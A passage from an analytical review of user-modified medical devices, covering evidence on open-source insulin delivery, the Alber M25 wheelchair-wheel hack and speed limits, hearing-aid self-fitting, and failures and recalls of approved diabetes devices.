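| CREATE, first 24 weeks | 44 | 20 | 15 |
| MiniMed 670G, 3 months | 124 | 31 | 10 |
| CREATE with its continuation | 44, then 94 | about 63 | 5 |

The crossover trial can't rule out a rate of severe hypoglycemia as high as the 181 events per 100 person-years that people in the Loop cohort recalled from before they started. CREATE is far more informative, and with its continuation it sets a tighter upper limit on the rate than the MiniMed 670G trial did. If the open-source trials are too small to show safety, so is the MiniMed 670G trial, although a manufacturer also has to report injuries once its product is on sale.

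Small size could explain why the Polish trial had no severe episodes, but probably not why CREATE had none. If AndroidAPS users had severe episodes as often as the Loop cohort, a trial as small as the Polish one would still have none about 60% of the time. At the same rate, CREATE's AID group would have had about four in the first 24 weeks, with only a 2% chance of none. But the control group also had none, and no program was adjusting their insulin. Most likely, the people who joined CREATE were at low risk, or taking part in a trial made them safer. Either way, CREATE can't show whether open-source AID raises or lowers the risk of severe hypoglycemia.

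The rule of three also doesn't account for differences in how prone people are to these episodes. Lum and colleagues found that people who recalled having an episode before the study were much more likely to have one during it. The Polish trial excluded anyone who had had one in the past year or couldn't feel their glucose falling, so its limit of 108 applies only to people like those it admitted.

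None of these studies is nearly large enough to estimate the risk of death. Ruling out a rate of one death per 1,000 person-years would take 3,000 person-years without a death, and the whole Loop cohort adds up to about 270.

### Results from a clinic and a cheaper set-up

The gains look smaller in an ordinary children's clinic. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, a study from British Columbia, used past medical records to compare 143 young people on open-source AID with 55 on Tandem's commercial system. The clinic described earlier had built and supported the open-source systems. After three months, average time in range had risen from 61.4% to 63.7% with open-source AID and from 58.6% to 65.7% with Tandem, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. HbA1c, however, fell more with open-source AID, from 7.4% to 7.0%,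 than with Tandem, from 7.4% to 7.2%.

A gain of about 2 points is much smaller than what enthusiasts report. Morrison and colleagues list an online survey of 209 families, recruited through Facebook groups, who said that time in range had risen from 64% to 81%. The families who answer such a survey are probably the ones for whom the system works, and they reported their own results.

The British Columbia researchers call open-source AID "non-inferior" to the commercial system. That term normally means that researchers chose in advance how much worse a treatment could be and still pass, but these researchers set no such margin. They also had less data over time. At 18 months, only 30 open-source users and 33 Tandem users had sensor readings, and the confidence interval ran from about 6 points worse to 6 points better.

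One person in each group lost consciousness from severe hypoglycemia, and nobody had ketoacidosis. The researchers searched hospital and clinic records for these events, so they would have missed any that a parent treated at home and never mentioned. They included only people who had used their system for at least six months, which leaves out anyone who went back to injections after a frightening night in the first week.

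A Brazilian survey gives more reason for concern. Ventura, Messias and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life of patients*, recruited 62 AndroidAPS users through social media. The participants used an older, cheaper glucose sensor with an add-on Bluetooth transmitter. The 39 people with sensor data had a good average time in range, 77.9%, but nearly a quarter were below 70%. The 39 also spent an average of 1.7% of the time, or about 24 minutes a day, below 54 mg/dL. The recommended maximum is 1%.

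The AndroidAPS users reported an average of 0.5 severe episodes a year, or 50 per 100 person-years. This is well below the 1.6 a year reported by people without automated delivery, but nearly three times the confirmed rate in the Loop cohort. About a quarter of those who answered a question on ketoacidosis reported one or two episodes a year, but it is unclear whether these happened before or after they started using AndroidAPS.

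These findings all rely on what respondents remembered, and the people without automation were younger and less likely to have a degree. Ventura and colleagues suggest that the sensor, the lack of structured training or the algorithm may explain the extra time at very low glucose. Their survey can't separate these explanations, but it gives reason not to assume that results from a trial with newer sensors and close support apply to someone using the cheapest parts that work.

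### Meals without warning, and patients in hospital

Users who don't announce meals to the program avoid a daily chore, but the program then has to give a lot of insulin based on sensor readings alone. Lal and colleagues review two trials of this approach, both with AndroidAPS.

In the first, Pancreas4ALL, 16 adolescents at a residential camp spent three days on each of three methods: counting carbohydrates, roughly describing the meal, and not announcing meals at all. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% with all three methods, and participants spent no more time at very low glucose when they didn't announce meals. Because the trial covered only nine days at a camp, it provides little evidence about a year of use at home.

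In the second, longer trial, CLOSE-IT, adults used the system with meal announcements for 12 weeks, and the researchers then randomly chose half of them to stop announcing meals for another 12. Time in range was 66% for those who stopped and 69% for those who continued. After adjustment, it was 2.2 points lower for those who stopped, with a confidence interval from 6.2 points worse to 1.7 points better, which met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority. These are preliminary results from a conference, and the trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets. Lal and colleagues, several of whom work on open-source systems, say that more robust trials are needed before this becomes routine.

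At the other extreme, patients can use the program without operating it. In *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested oref0 on surgical patients in a Chinese hospital, none of whom had type 1 diabetes. Of the 49 patients, 25 used open-source AID and 24 used an ordinary pump, for up to two weeks. Nurses gave the meal boluses, and staff took the devices off before each operation.

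Patients' glucose was in range 76.4% of the time with automated insulin delivery (AID) and 61.2% without it. No patient had severe hypoglycemia, defined in the trial as glucose below 40 mg/dL, but Ma and colleagues say their trial was too small to detect rare events. The trial supports using the algorithm under medical supervision, but provides no evidence about whether patients can safely build and run their own systems.

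### Who is missing from the studies?

The Loop study's analysis left out 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly all because they sent too little data or none. People had to supply at least 14 days of sensor readings after starting to be included. Some of the 241 may have been too busy, but others may have tried Loop, disliked or feared what it did, and stopped. Another 77 stopped sending Loop data before the six months were up. Fifteen of them said they had given up Loop, and nobody knows whether the other 62 did too.

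The people who remained were mostly wealthy and already had good control of their blood sugar. Only 33 reported a household income below $50,000. Lum and colleagues found similar gains in time in range for this poorer group. But following 33 people for half a year gives only about 16 person-years of data, and at the cohort's average rate we would expect three severe episodes in that time. Even if the group's true rate were twice as high, the study could easily have missed the difference by chance.

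Many of the researchers also had a stake in the results. Lum's co-authors included staff of Tidepool, which planned to use the data to seek US clearance for its own version of Loop and received that clearance in 2023. De Bock co-wrote the CREATE paper, the commentary on the crossover trial and the review by Lal and colleagues. These ties don't justify rejecting the findings, particularly when a randomized trial measures glucose by sensor, but replication by people outside the movement would be stronger evidence.

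The evidence is good for people who already know how to use a pump, want the system and get help setting it up. Open-source AID keeps their glucose in range for longer than a pump without automation, and no study has found that it makes severe hypoglycemia more common. Wilkinson and de Bock conclude that the risks and benefits are "probably comparable" to those of commercial systems, at least on average. That conclusion is reasonable for glucose control but still a guess for rare, serious harm.

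The studies don't support that conclusion for people who have never used a pump, have recently had a severe low, or have nobody to ask when the system fails, because too few such people, or none, took part. The studies also provide little evidence about the risk that users add by changing the code. Everyone in the Polish trial received the same version of the app. People in the Loop cohort ran several variants, but 51 severe episodes are too few to show whether one variant is more dangerous than another.

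## What do wheelchair and hearing-aid users modify, and at whose risk?

There seems to be no study of modified wheelchairs or hearing aids comparable to the Loop study, in which researchers followed hundreds of people who used a system they had built themselves. Anyone judging these modifications has to rely on how the devices work, manufacturers' warnings, and accounts from a few users. For hearing aids, there are also trials of a milder form of user modification.

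### From the joystick to the motors

A power wheelchair usually has one motor for each of its two drive wheels and steers by driving them at different speeds. Several manufacturers use a control system called R-net, which has at least a joystick module and a power module. According to Curtiss-Wright's *R-net Technical Manual* (2015), the chair goes faster the further the user pushes the joystick, and brakes when the user lets go.

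A program turns the push on the joystick into movement. It roughly multiplies the joystick's position by a maximum speed, so half a push on a chair with a maximum of 6 km/h means about 3 km/h. An acceleration setting determines how quickly the chair reaches that speed, and a deceleration setting determines how quickly it slows down before the parking brakes lock. Turning has its own settings.

The right settings depend on the person. A chair that slows by 1 metre per second every second needs 1.4 metres to stop from 6 km/h. Doubling the deceleration halves that distance, but it may pitch someone with weak trunk muscles forward out of the seat. Users can switch between stored profiles, such as a slow one for indoors and a faster one for the street.

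R-net also has safeguards that work whatever the user does with the joystick. Its computer runs safety checks up to 100 times a second and stops the chair if it finds a serious fault. The chair won't move if the user is already pushing the joystick when it switches on. R-net can also slow the chair or prevent it from driving when the seat is raised, because a high seat makes the chair easier to tip.

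Manufacturers sometimes get these limits wrong themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists a March 2024 recall by Permobil, whose firmware lacked a speed restriction for seats raised by more than 50 mm, so the chair could tip over or the user could fall out. Permobil recalled firmware again in June 2025 because it lacked some of the logic that should stop the chair from driving in certain conditions, according to another FDA notice. Permobil corrected both faults with remote updates, which a chair's owner could hardly have written without access to the code.

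### Who may program a power chair?

Curtiss-Wright says that only healthcare professionals with in-depth knowledge of its electronics should program R-net, because wrong settings could make a chair unsafe. It accepts no liability once anyone changes the factory values. This is strange, since the point of programming is to replace those values with ones that suit the user.

The lock on the chair's settings is weak. Dealers change them by connecting a programming tool to the chair, and the newer version is a small Wi-Fi device that works with any web browser. Curtiss-Wright advertises on its *Wireless Programmer* product page that the device needs no authorization process and that "possession of the Dongle provides security against unauthorised programming." A user who buys one can therefore access the same settings as the dealer. AAPS, the Android insulin app, requires people to pass an exam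 before it adjusts their pump, but R-net requires only the right hardware.

In *Wheelchair guidance*, a thread on the forum of the open-source autopilot project ArduPilot, a wheelchair user describes trying to add assisted navigation for people who can control very few parts of their body. The user planned to connect a small computer to the chair's R-net wiring. Communication was unstable, and then the chair began "behaving erratically even when disconnected from any add on controls." Buttons moved the wrong parts of the seat. The user bought a programming device after running into these problems.

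The user says the problems began when they connected a used Omni, a module that professionals use to attach special controls such as head switches, and continued after they removed it. They planned to reset whatever programming the Omni still held, but didn't yet know the cause. It could have been the Omni, the two add-on computers, or a fault that would have appeared anyway. One report isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but it shows that unplugging an add-on may not restore the chair, so a user who wants to go back needs a record of the original settings and a way to load them.

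### The wheels with a paid speed limit

The Alber e-motion M25 power-assist wheels, which the roll2own volunteers document, replace the two large wheels of a manual wheelchair. A sensor on each push rim measures the user's push. Anyone can choose between preset driving profiles in Alber's phone app, but the individual settings are behind a PIN meant for dealers and therapists. Alber's *Information for Therapists and DME Dealers* (2026) explains what can go wrong with them:

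| Setting | Range | Risk or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Torque (turning force) | 10 to 100%, where 100% is 40 newton-metres per wheel | Too much on level ground can tilt the chair slightly backwards |
| Start-up time | 5 levels | A short time makes the power harder to control |
| Follow-up time (how long the motor keeps helping after a push) | 5 levels | A long time indoors can lead to collisions |
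| Maximum assisted speed | 2 to 6 km/h, or 8.5 with a paid upgrade | Inexperienced or cognitively impaired users may need a lower limit |
| Size of each cruise-speed step | 0.1 to 1 km/h | Slowing too quickly on a slope can tip a user with little upper-body stability out of the chair |

These are good reasons to have someone watch a new user try out the settings, and Alber recommends changing the settings step by step as the user drives. But these reasons don't explain why the higher speed costs extra.

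A security researcher and M25 user who goes by elfy took up that question in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Hamburg. According to the abstract of *Pwn2Roll*, the wheels cost €6,000. Raising the top speed from 6 to 8.5 km/h costs another €99.99, and elfy objects to paying extra for enough speed to catch a bus. A Bluetooth remote control costs €595. A few hundred lines of code could replace nearly €2,000 worth of extras.

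According to heise's *39C3*, a news report on the talk, elfy found that paying only reveals extra controls in the app and changes nothing in the wheels. The 6 km/h limit therefore depends on the app, which a user can replace. The dealer settings were no better protected, since their password had appeared in online documents.

The second finding matters more for safety. The app and the wheels encrypt their messages with a key that comes from a QR code, which Alber had put on a sticker on each wheel. Anyone who photographed the stickers could get the keys. "With this key, you can completely take over the wheelchair," elfy said, and asked the audience not to scan other people's wheels.

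The same sticker that lets owners use their own software could also let a stranger control the chair. roll2own's *m5squared*, the software that came out of this work, is only for people's own wheels, and the project suggests taping over the codes. It also warns users that a health insurer may own the wheels and that "misconfigured parameters do things."

### How Alber responded

The complaint about prices predated the talk. Hackaday's *The insurance buys the wheelchair but not the app to run it* (2024) reported that Dutch users had received Alber products through their insurance and then found that some features cost extra. Alber's defence seemed to be that the products work without the upgrades. One reader added that people who pay for extras may keep the basic product cheaper for everyone else.

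The Hackaday article advised against breaking the locks, though many of its readers could have done so. Wheelchairs have to meet standards that protect their users, and the article recommended shaming the company into changing its prices instead. One reader called this patronising, arguing that engineers use wheelchairs too and can judge the safety of their own equipment. That is a good reply about the user's own safety, but a wheelchair can also run into other people.

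Alber changed its stickers and instructions in April 2026. In its German user manual, *Gebrauchsanweisung e-motion M25* (2026), Alber tells owners to peel off the codes after connecting their phone and stick them inside the manual. In a safety notice dated August 14, Alber (2026) reported two attempts to hack the M25, without serious consequences. It did not name elfy or say who had made the attempts. Alber repeated the sticker advice to owners of wheels made since 2021. For older wheels, which have no QR code, it issued an update that permanently turns off remote control and cruise mode, in which the wheels hold a speed without repeated pushing.

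Removing the sticker is a sensible fix because it keeps passers-by out and lets the owner keep the key. The fix for older wheels removes two functions, even for owners who never modified anything.

The manual also claims that even a successful attack couldn't make the chair move unintentionally, because the motors would stop helping. That may be right if the attacker breaks the Bluetooth connection, but it doesn't cover the case elfy described, in which the attacker has the key and sends commands that the wheels accept as genuine.

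Stopping the motors is not always safe either. If the connection drops in cruise mode on a downhill slope, the wheels coast and the chair can speed up, so the user has to brake by hand. Alber tells users to keep their hands near the rims and not to use cruise mode on slopes at all. A wheelchair on a ramp has no safe default like that of an insulin pump, which goes back to a rate the user has already lived with when it loses its connection.

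### Twice the energy

The energy of a moving chair is

> energy = ½ × mass × speed²

Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so going from 6 to 8.5 km/h almost exactly doubles it. A 75 kg user in a 15 kg chair with the M25's pair of wheels (15.6 kg in total) has a combined kinetic energy of about 147 joules at 6 km/h, the same as after a fall of 14 cm. At 8.5 km/h it is 294 joules, the same as after a fall of 28 cm.

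Part of that energy goes into whoever the chair hits. Suppose it runs into a standing 70 kg pedestrian from behind and the two move on together. The pedestrian then moves at 3.6 km/h after the slower collision and 5.1 km/h after the faster one. The energy absorbed by bodies and metal also doubles, from about 58 to 117 joules. These are simple estimates, and the injury depends more on what the footrest hits and how the person lands. An old person who falls on a pavement can break a hip at either speed.

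The user also has less chance of avoiding the collision. If the user takes one second to react and the deceleration is the same as before, stopping takes about 3 metres from 6 km/h and about 5 metres from 8.5 km/h.

People who pay €99.99 get the same speed and the same energy, so this is not an argument against modification in particular. A heavy power chair can carry more energy at the lower speed. The ArduPilot user and chair together weigh over 600 pounds (272 kg), so they carry at least 378 joules at 6 km/h. Alber also lets users of up to 100 kg coast downhill at up to 15 km/h, and heavier users at up to 10 km/h. The wheels should therefore easily withstand the higher assisted speed, although the user may reach it far more often on a crowded pavement.

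The law treats the two speeds differently in some places. In Germany, motorised wheelchairs built to go no faster than 6 km/h are exempt from compulsory insurance, according to the insurer Allianz. roll2own warns that anything faster must be registered for use in public, even if the user bought Alber's upgrade. A pedestrian hurt by an unregistered chair may find that no insurer will pay, which matters more to other people on the pavement than whether the user paid Alber.

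### Gain and maximum output

A hearing aid's settings start from an audiogram, a chart of the quietest tones a person can hear at different pitches, usually from 250 to 8,000 hertz. Loudness is given in decibels, where 0 is about the quietest sound a healthy young adult can hear. Someone who can't hear a 2,000-hertz tone until it reaches 50 decibels has a moderate loss at that pitch, which is important for recognizing consonants.

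Gain is the number of decibels the aid adds. An old rule of thumb sets it at half the loss, or 25 decibels in this case. Modern formulas vary it by pitch and add more to soft sounds than to loud ones, because people with the most common kind of hearing loss often find loud sounds about as loud as people with normal hearing do. Maximum output is the loudest sound the aid can produce. If a door slams at 100 decibels and the aid adds 25, the wearer gets 125 decibels, unless the maximum output is set lower, at 110 for example.

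Someone who programs their own hearing aids needs the manufacturer's fitting software and a way to connect it to the aids. Many current models connect through a wireless programmer such as the Noahlink Wireless, a small box that plugs into a computer and communicates with the aids by Bluetooth. The user can then change the amplification at each pitch for soft, medium and loud sounds. Other settings control noise reduction, the direction in which the microphones are most sensitive, and separate programs for music or restaurants. Many of these changes can't hurt anyone. For example, a wearer who turns noise reduction up too far will find that speech sounds dull and can turn it down again.

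Gain and maximum output are the dangerous settings on a hearing aid. Ten more decibels means ten times the sound energy. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommends that workers spend no more than eight hours a day at 85 decibels, and half as long for every 3 decibels above that. By that rule, 95 decibels is acceptable for about 48 minutes. The limit wasn't designed for hearing aids, and people with severe hearing loss may need more sound than it allows, but it shows that a seemingly small adjustment can use up a day's safe exposure in under an hour.

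### The audiologists' objections

Manufacturers generally give hearing-aid fitting software only to professionals. Some retail chains sell aids that only the chain's own software can program. Even audiologists outside the chain can't adjust these aids, so a customer who moves may have to keep going back to the same chain or buy new ones. This restriction has no obvious safety reason.

Audiologists have better arguments for their own role, including the risk of over-amplification. The software displays an estimate of the sound level at the eardrum, but the real level depends on the size of the ear canal and how tightly the earpiece fits. An audiologist can measure it with a thin tube in the ear canal, which few people can do at home. Measuring matters most for children, because the same setting produces a louder sound in a smaller ear canal and a young child may be unable to say that it hurts.

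The other objection is that people will miss a disease. Hearing loss in one ear can be the first sign of a tumour on the nerve that connects the ear to the brain. Sudden hearing loss needs treatment within days or weeks, before it becomes permanent. Someone who can adjust their own hearing aids may turn up the one in the weaker ear and put off the appointment where a clinician would have found the cause.

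Part of the answer is Robert Mandara's point that the audiologist can't hear what the wearer hears. Many people who program their own hearing aids also start with a professional's test and settings, and can save a copy of those settings before they change anything.

That reply is strong on comfort and clarity, where the wearer's judgment is better evidence than a formula. It is weaker on maximum output, because sound can damage hearing at levels that don't hurt. It doesn't answer the point about disease, which is about who examines the ear. A wearer can change the settings every week and still have a hearing test each year, but an audiologist who refuses to see people who program their own aids makes a missed tumour more likely.

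### Trials of self-fitting

Randomized trials have compared professional fitting with approaches that leave more to the wearer. In *The Effects of Service-Delivery Model and Purchase Price on Hearing-Aid Outcomes in Older Adults*, Humes, Rogers and colleagues (2017) gave the same model of hearing aid to 154 people aged 55 to 79 with mild to moderate hearing loss. Audiologists fitted one group, a second group chose their own from aids the researchers had already programmed, and a third got aids set to give no useful amplification.

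After six weeks, the people who had chosen for themselves reported almost as much benefit as those with an audiologist, but they were less satisfied. 55% wanted to keep their aids, compared with 81% in the audiologists' group. In the placebo group, 36% also wanted to keep theirs, so wanting to keep a hearing aid is not very good evidence that it works.

These participants picked a setting but didn't adjust it. De Sousa, Manchaiah and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to self-programming in *Effectiveness of an Over-the-Counter Self-fitting Hearing Aid Compared With an Audiologist-Fitted Hearing Aid*. In their trial, 64 adults used the same device, and half of them set it up with a phone app. The self-fitting group was doing slightly better after two weeks, but by six weeks the groups didn't differ meaningfully in the benefit they reported or in how well they understood speech in noise.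 De Wet Swanepoel, a co-author, co-founded the company behind the device, so an independent repeat would be useful.

The two trials suggest that adults with mild to moderate hearing loss can do about as well without an audiologist setting their aids. They don't show that using professional software at home is safe, because the participants used pre-programmed aids or an app made for lay people. None of them had to find the right maximum output in software that is also used for people who are nearly deaf. Over-the-counter aids in the United States also have a legal limit on their output.

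The trials were also too short to detect gradual damage. Thirty-two people using an app for six weeks is less than four person-years of use, and noise usually takes much longer than six weeks to damage hearing.

### Compared with insulin

The three kinds of device differ in who gets hurt, how quickly, whether the user notices, and whether anyone can undo the change.

| | Insulin program | Wheelchair controller | Hearing aid |
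|---|---|---|---|
| Who is hurt? | The wearer | The user and people nearby | The wearer |
| How fast? | Within hours | Within a second or two | Usually over months or years, though a very loud sound can do it at once |
| Does the user notice? | Often, but perhaps not when asleep or when the sensor is wrong | Yes, but possibly too late to stop | Discomfort, yes; slow damage, often not |
| Can it be undone? | The setting can, the dose can't, though sugar counteracts it | The setting can, an injury may not heal | The setting can, but lost hearing rarely comes back |

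The wheelchair is the only one of the three devices that regularly puts strangers at risk. The user's consent is therefore a weaker justification for modifying it than for modifying an insulin system, and a speed limit or compulsory insurance is easier to justify. But a wheelchair is also the easiest to test. Its user can try a new setting in an empty car park at walking pace, wearing a seat belt and with a friend nearby. Someone with a new insulin program can first run it in open loop, where it only suggests doses, but eventually has to let it dose real insulin.

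Safety limits also differ in how much they interfere with a device's usefulness. No cap on insulin can make a false sensor reading harmless and still allow enough to treat real high blood sugar. A hearing aid's ceiling has less of a drawback, because holding a slammed door to 110 decibels doesn't affect quiet conversation, though the right ceiling differs between wearers. A wheelchair speed limit falls in between, because it makes every trip safer for pedestrians but slows the user down even when they need to catch a bus.

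For most settings, hearing aids are probably the safest of these devices to modify, but their worst failure is the hardest to detect. A person whose aids are slightly too loud may lose a little hearing, find speech less clear, and turn the gain up again. The loss could look just like ageing on the next audiogram, so neither the wearer nor the audiologist would have particular reason to suspect the settings.

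## What has gone wrong, and who recorded it?

The best-known injury from a home-built insulin system is the overdose that prompted the FDA's warning of May 17, 2019. Few facts about it have been published, and its cause is still unknown.

### The overdose of 2019

A glucose sensor produces an electrical signal, which a program has to convert into a glucose value. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019), which repeats much of the agency's notice, describes a patient who wore an FDA-authorized sensor but used a separate device to receive and convert the signal, with an algorithm the FDA had never evaluated. The device repeatedly sent false high readings to an automated insulin delivery (AID) system, which was also unauthorized, and the system gave too much insulin in response.

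Accounts differ on how close the patient came to dying. Medtech Insight's *QUOTED. 22 May 2019. US FDA* (2019) reports that the patient "nearly" died, but the FDA wrote in its press release only that the overdose required medical attention. According to AJMC's *FDA Issues Warning on Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas*, the developers of OpenAPS, Loop and AndroidAPS jointly announced that the patient lived outside the United States and had recovered.

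Mulero (2019), in *Patient Use of Unapproved Diabetes Management Devices Poses Insulin Dosing Risks*, quotes a few more details from the OpenAPS developers. The patient wore Abbott's FreeStyle Libre with a MiaoMiao, an add-on reader made by another company. The dosing system used some version of the OpenAPS algorithm, but the developers didn't know which one. They had asked for more information and received none. The FDA declined to comment on specific products.

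The FDA could not tell whether the converter had produced wrong glucose values or the dosing software had misread what it received. The difference matters to other users because a faulty converter endangers everyone who relies on it, whichever dosing program they run, while a fault in the dosing software could also affect people with a different sensor. The developers couldn't look for a fault in the dosing software without knowing its version.

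Nobody has published the patient's limits on pump rate and active insulin. If the patient had raised them, the case illustrates the danger of loose settings, but if they were tight, they may have kept the overdose from becoming fatal. The case confirms that false readings can cause an automated overdose, but we can't tell from it how well the safeguards worked.

It also shows that combining authorized parts doesn't guarantee a safe system. A University of Birmingham blog post quotes the safety information for a later sensor, the FreeStyle Libre 2, which rules out any use with automated insulin dosing. People who interpret the readings themselves can wait for several in a row before they act, but a dosing program may act on each one.

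### Has it happened again?

Searches of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, turn up no case report of a second overdose like this one or of a death caused by open-source AID. A case could easily have appeared only in a conference abstract or never reached a journal.

Some studies recorded unfavourable results. Morrison and colleagues describe one in which school-age children had slightly low glucose (about 54 to 68 mg/dL) 2.6% of the time before they started AndroidAPS and 3.8% of the time after six months on it. In another, 22 children had low glucose 5% of the time during three nights on AndroidAPS, compared with 3% on a pump and sensor without automation. Most studies in the review found the opposite, and these results are not injuries, but they are a reason to watch children's glucose closely when a program takes over their insulin dosing.

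Problems with modified wheelchairs and hearing aids are harder to trace. The owner of the erratic power chair described earlier made its fault public by asking for help on a forum, and Alber disclosed the two attempts to hack its wheels in a notice. Even a complete search of injury reports would reveal little about hearing aids that are too loud, because they damage hearing slowly and the loss looks like an effect of ageing.

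### The missing bolus button

Most faults in open-source AID become known through the volunteers who maintain it. In September 2025, Apple released iOS 26, a new version of the iPhone's operating system. Loop and Learn (2025), a volunteer group that supports users of Loop and Trio, told them in its September 19 newsletter not to install it yet. On iOS 26, Loop users could lose the ability to give a bolus manually or record insulin from a pen or syringe, and some buttons had turned grey. Trio had a smaller problem with its toolbar.

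The first two faults are worse together. Someone who can't bolus for dinner through the app may inject the insulin with a pen instead. If they can't record the injection, Loop doesn't count it as active insulin and may respond to the rising glucose by adding more, which gives the person two doses for one meal.

The volunteers had already released Loop 3.8, which supported iOS 26, but still advised people to wait. Version 3.8.1 followed on September 23. By October 15, Loop and Learn was telling users that they needed 3.8.1 to bolus manually on iOS 26 and that some problems with changing therapy settings remained. It called the lost bolus button a big issue because "lots of people aren't getting the message." Neither newsletter mentions an injury.

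The volunteers found the fault early and described it candidly, including the parts they had not fixed. But their warnings reach only people who read the newsletter, check the website or follow the Facebook group. A phone with automatic updates turned on may install iOS 26 overnight, before its owner has seen a warning.

The app can also stop working if its user hasn't accepted Apple's developer agreement, which Apple requires of people who build their own apps. The September newsletter warned that users who had not signed by June 24 were near the end of their last 90-day build, and that their apps would stop working by September 22. A company that sells an insulin pump can deal with Apple once for all its customers, but each Loop user has to remember to sign.

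### Failures of approved devices

Approved devices also fail, and phone software is a common cause. Tandem released version 2.7 of its t:connect iPhone app on February 12, 2024. The app could crash repeatedly as iOS restarted it, and each restart added Bluetooth traffic that drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* lists 85,863 recalled copies of the app, with 224 reported injuries and no deaths by April 15.

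Tandem could write to every affected customer, but it needed two attempts to fix the fault. It recommended version 2.7.1 in March, then acknowledged in August that some pumps with that version still lost power too fast (Tandem Diabetes Care, 2024). Version 2.8.2 came out on August 20, more than six months after the faulty release.

A fault in some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors made them read below the wearer's true glucose, so people could eat sugar they didn't need or skip insulin they needed. Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths by November 14, 2025, according to an FDA alert reproduced in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*. The FDA's later *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of January 7, 2026.

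The table also lists two Tandem pump recalls. *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (American College of Physicians, 2025) gives the figures for the t:slim X2, and *FDA* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of the FDA's notice, gives those for the Mobi.

| Device | Fault | Harm reported | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem t:connect 2.7 app | Drained the pump's battery, which stopped the insulin | 224 injuries, no deaths | April 15, 2024 |
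| Tandem t:slim X2 pump | A speaker problem could stop the insulin | 700 adverse events, 59 injuries | September 2025 |
| Abbott Libre 3 and 3 Plus sensors | Readings below true glucose | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths | January 7, 2026 |
| Tandem Mobi pump | False blockage alarms stopped the insulin | 1,248 serious injuries, no deaths | October 28, 2026 |

In all four cases the main danger was too little insulin. The closest commercial parallel to the 2019 overdose is a smaller recall, of 85 units, involving Tandem's Control-IQ+ dosing software, which could misread glucose trends and give too much insulin. The FDA traced the fault to a change in the software's design. PlainRecalls' *t:slim X2 insulin pump with Interoperable Technology, Control-IQ+ technology* (2025), a copy of another FDA record, covers 122,958 units whose software could give an unexpected automatic dose. Regulatory approval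 doesn't rule out the kind of failure that people fear from home-built systems, but it does mean that a company has to find the affected pumps and explain the fault.

Kühn (2025), in *Seven Diabetes Patients Die Due to Undisclosed Bug*, complains that Abbott's notice is too vague for outsiders to tell whether hardware or software failed. Kühn, a free software campaigner who had worn one of the recalled sensors, still calls the fault a bug. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA flags Abbott glucose sensors after deaths, injuries*, Abbott blamed a manufacturing issue, which published source code might not have revealed. Kühn concedes that open code wouldn't necessarily have saved anyone. Kühn's stronger point is that nobody outside Abbott and the regulator can check the explanation.

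These faults can also affect home-built systems, which use the same commercial pumps and sensors. If a sensor reads too low, an open-source program will withhold insulin, just as an approved one would. Any resulting injury might be recorded as a sensor failure, a home-built system failure, or neither.

### What is in MAUDE?

Most reports of device injuries in the United States end up in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Manufacturers must report when they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, while patients and doctors may report voluntarily.

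Consumer Reports' *When Diabetes Devices Fail* counted almost 400 deaths and 66,000 injuries linked to common diabetes devices between January 2019 and July 2020, and found that diabetes devices generate more reports than any other category. The FDA attributed the high number of reports to the number of Americans who use the devices, 25 to 30 million. Madris Kinard, a former FDA analyst, doubted that this fully explained it. Kinard also noted that it is easy to blame the wrong device when a patient uses several at once.

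A mandatory report doesn't guarantee a quick repair. Consumer Reports describes an Arkansas woman who died in January 2016 after her Medtronic pump delivered five or six days' worth of insulin in 18 hours, according to court documents. Her husband sued, blaming a flaw in the infusion set, the tubing between pump and body. Medtronic had issued a safety notice about that flaw in June 2013 and received 750 complaints within the next year, but it didn't recall the old sets until September 2017. The company attributed the problem to user error, and the parties settled out of court.

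Reports can also be late or of poor quality. In March 2014, the FDA warned the sensor maker Dexcom that its procedures for handling reportable events were inadequate. Kinard said that by the time Consumer Reports published its investigation, more than 100,000 device reports were arriving each month. FDA staff would read reports of deaths first, then injuries, and might never reach the malfunction reports that could have warned them of later deaths.

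### Two attempts to rank the systems

Researchers and bloggers have nevertheless used MAUDE to compare commercial AID systems. Ferguson and Lin (2024), in *Themes, Rates, and Risk of Adverse Events of the Artificial Pancreas*, searched it by device name and kept 101 reports. They assumed that people report only one event in a hundred, and calculated:

> adjusted event rate = (reports × 100) ÷ estimated units sold

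For Tandem, this gives 1 × 100 ÷ 200,000, or 50 events per 100,000 pumps. The rate is 300 for Insulet, which makes the Omnipod, and 2,771 for Medtronic.

None of these rates is reliable. The manufacturers keep their sales figures confidential, so the denominators are guesses. The factor of 100 is also a guess, and if people report one event in ten rather than one in a hundred, every rate falls by nine tenths. The numerators look even less reliable. Ferguson and Lin found a single report for Tandem's pump, but a later search by the diabetes technology blog Diabettech found 1,508 injury and death reports for the same pump with its Control-IQ software. Diabettech's data run to January 2026, more than two years longer, but the extra time can't plausibly explain such a large gap, so the first search most likely missed nearly all the reports.

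Diabettech's *BetaBionics’ iLet and the MAUDE Red Flag* tried to avoid the sales problem by looking only at reports already classed as an injury or a death. It counted how many of these contained words such as "seizure", "unconscious" or "ambulance", which it took as a sign of extremely low glucose. It focused mainly on the iLet, a Beta Bionics pump that sets doses without users entering basal rates or an insulin sensitivity factor.

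| System | Injury and death reports | With words suggesting a very severe low | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLet | 76 | 29 | 38% |
| Omnipod 5 | 589 | 76 | 13% |
| Medtronic 670G, 770G and 780G | 5,065 | 260 | 5% |
| Tandem t:slim X2 with Control-IQ | 1,508 | 29 | 2% |

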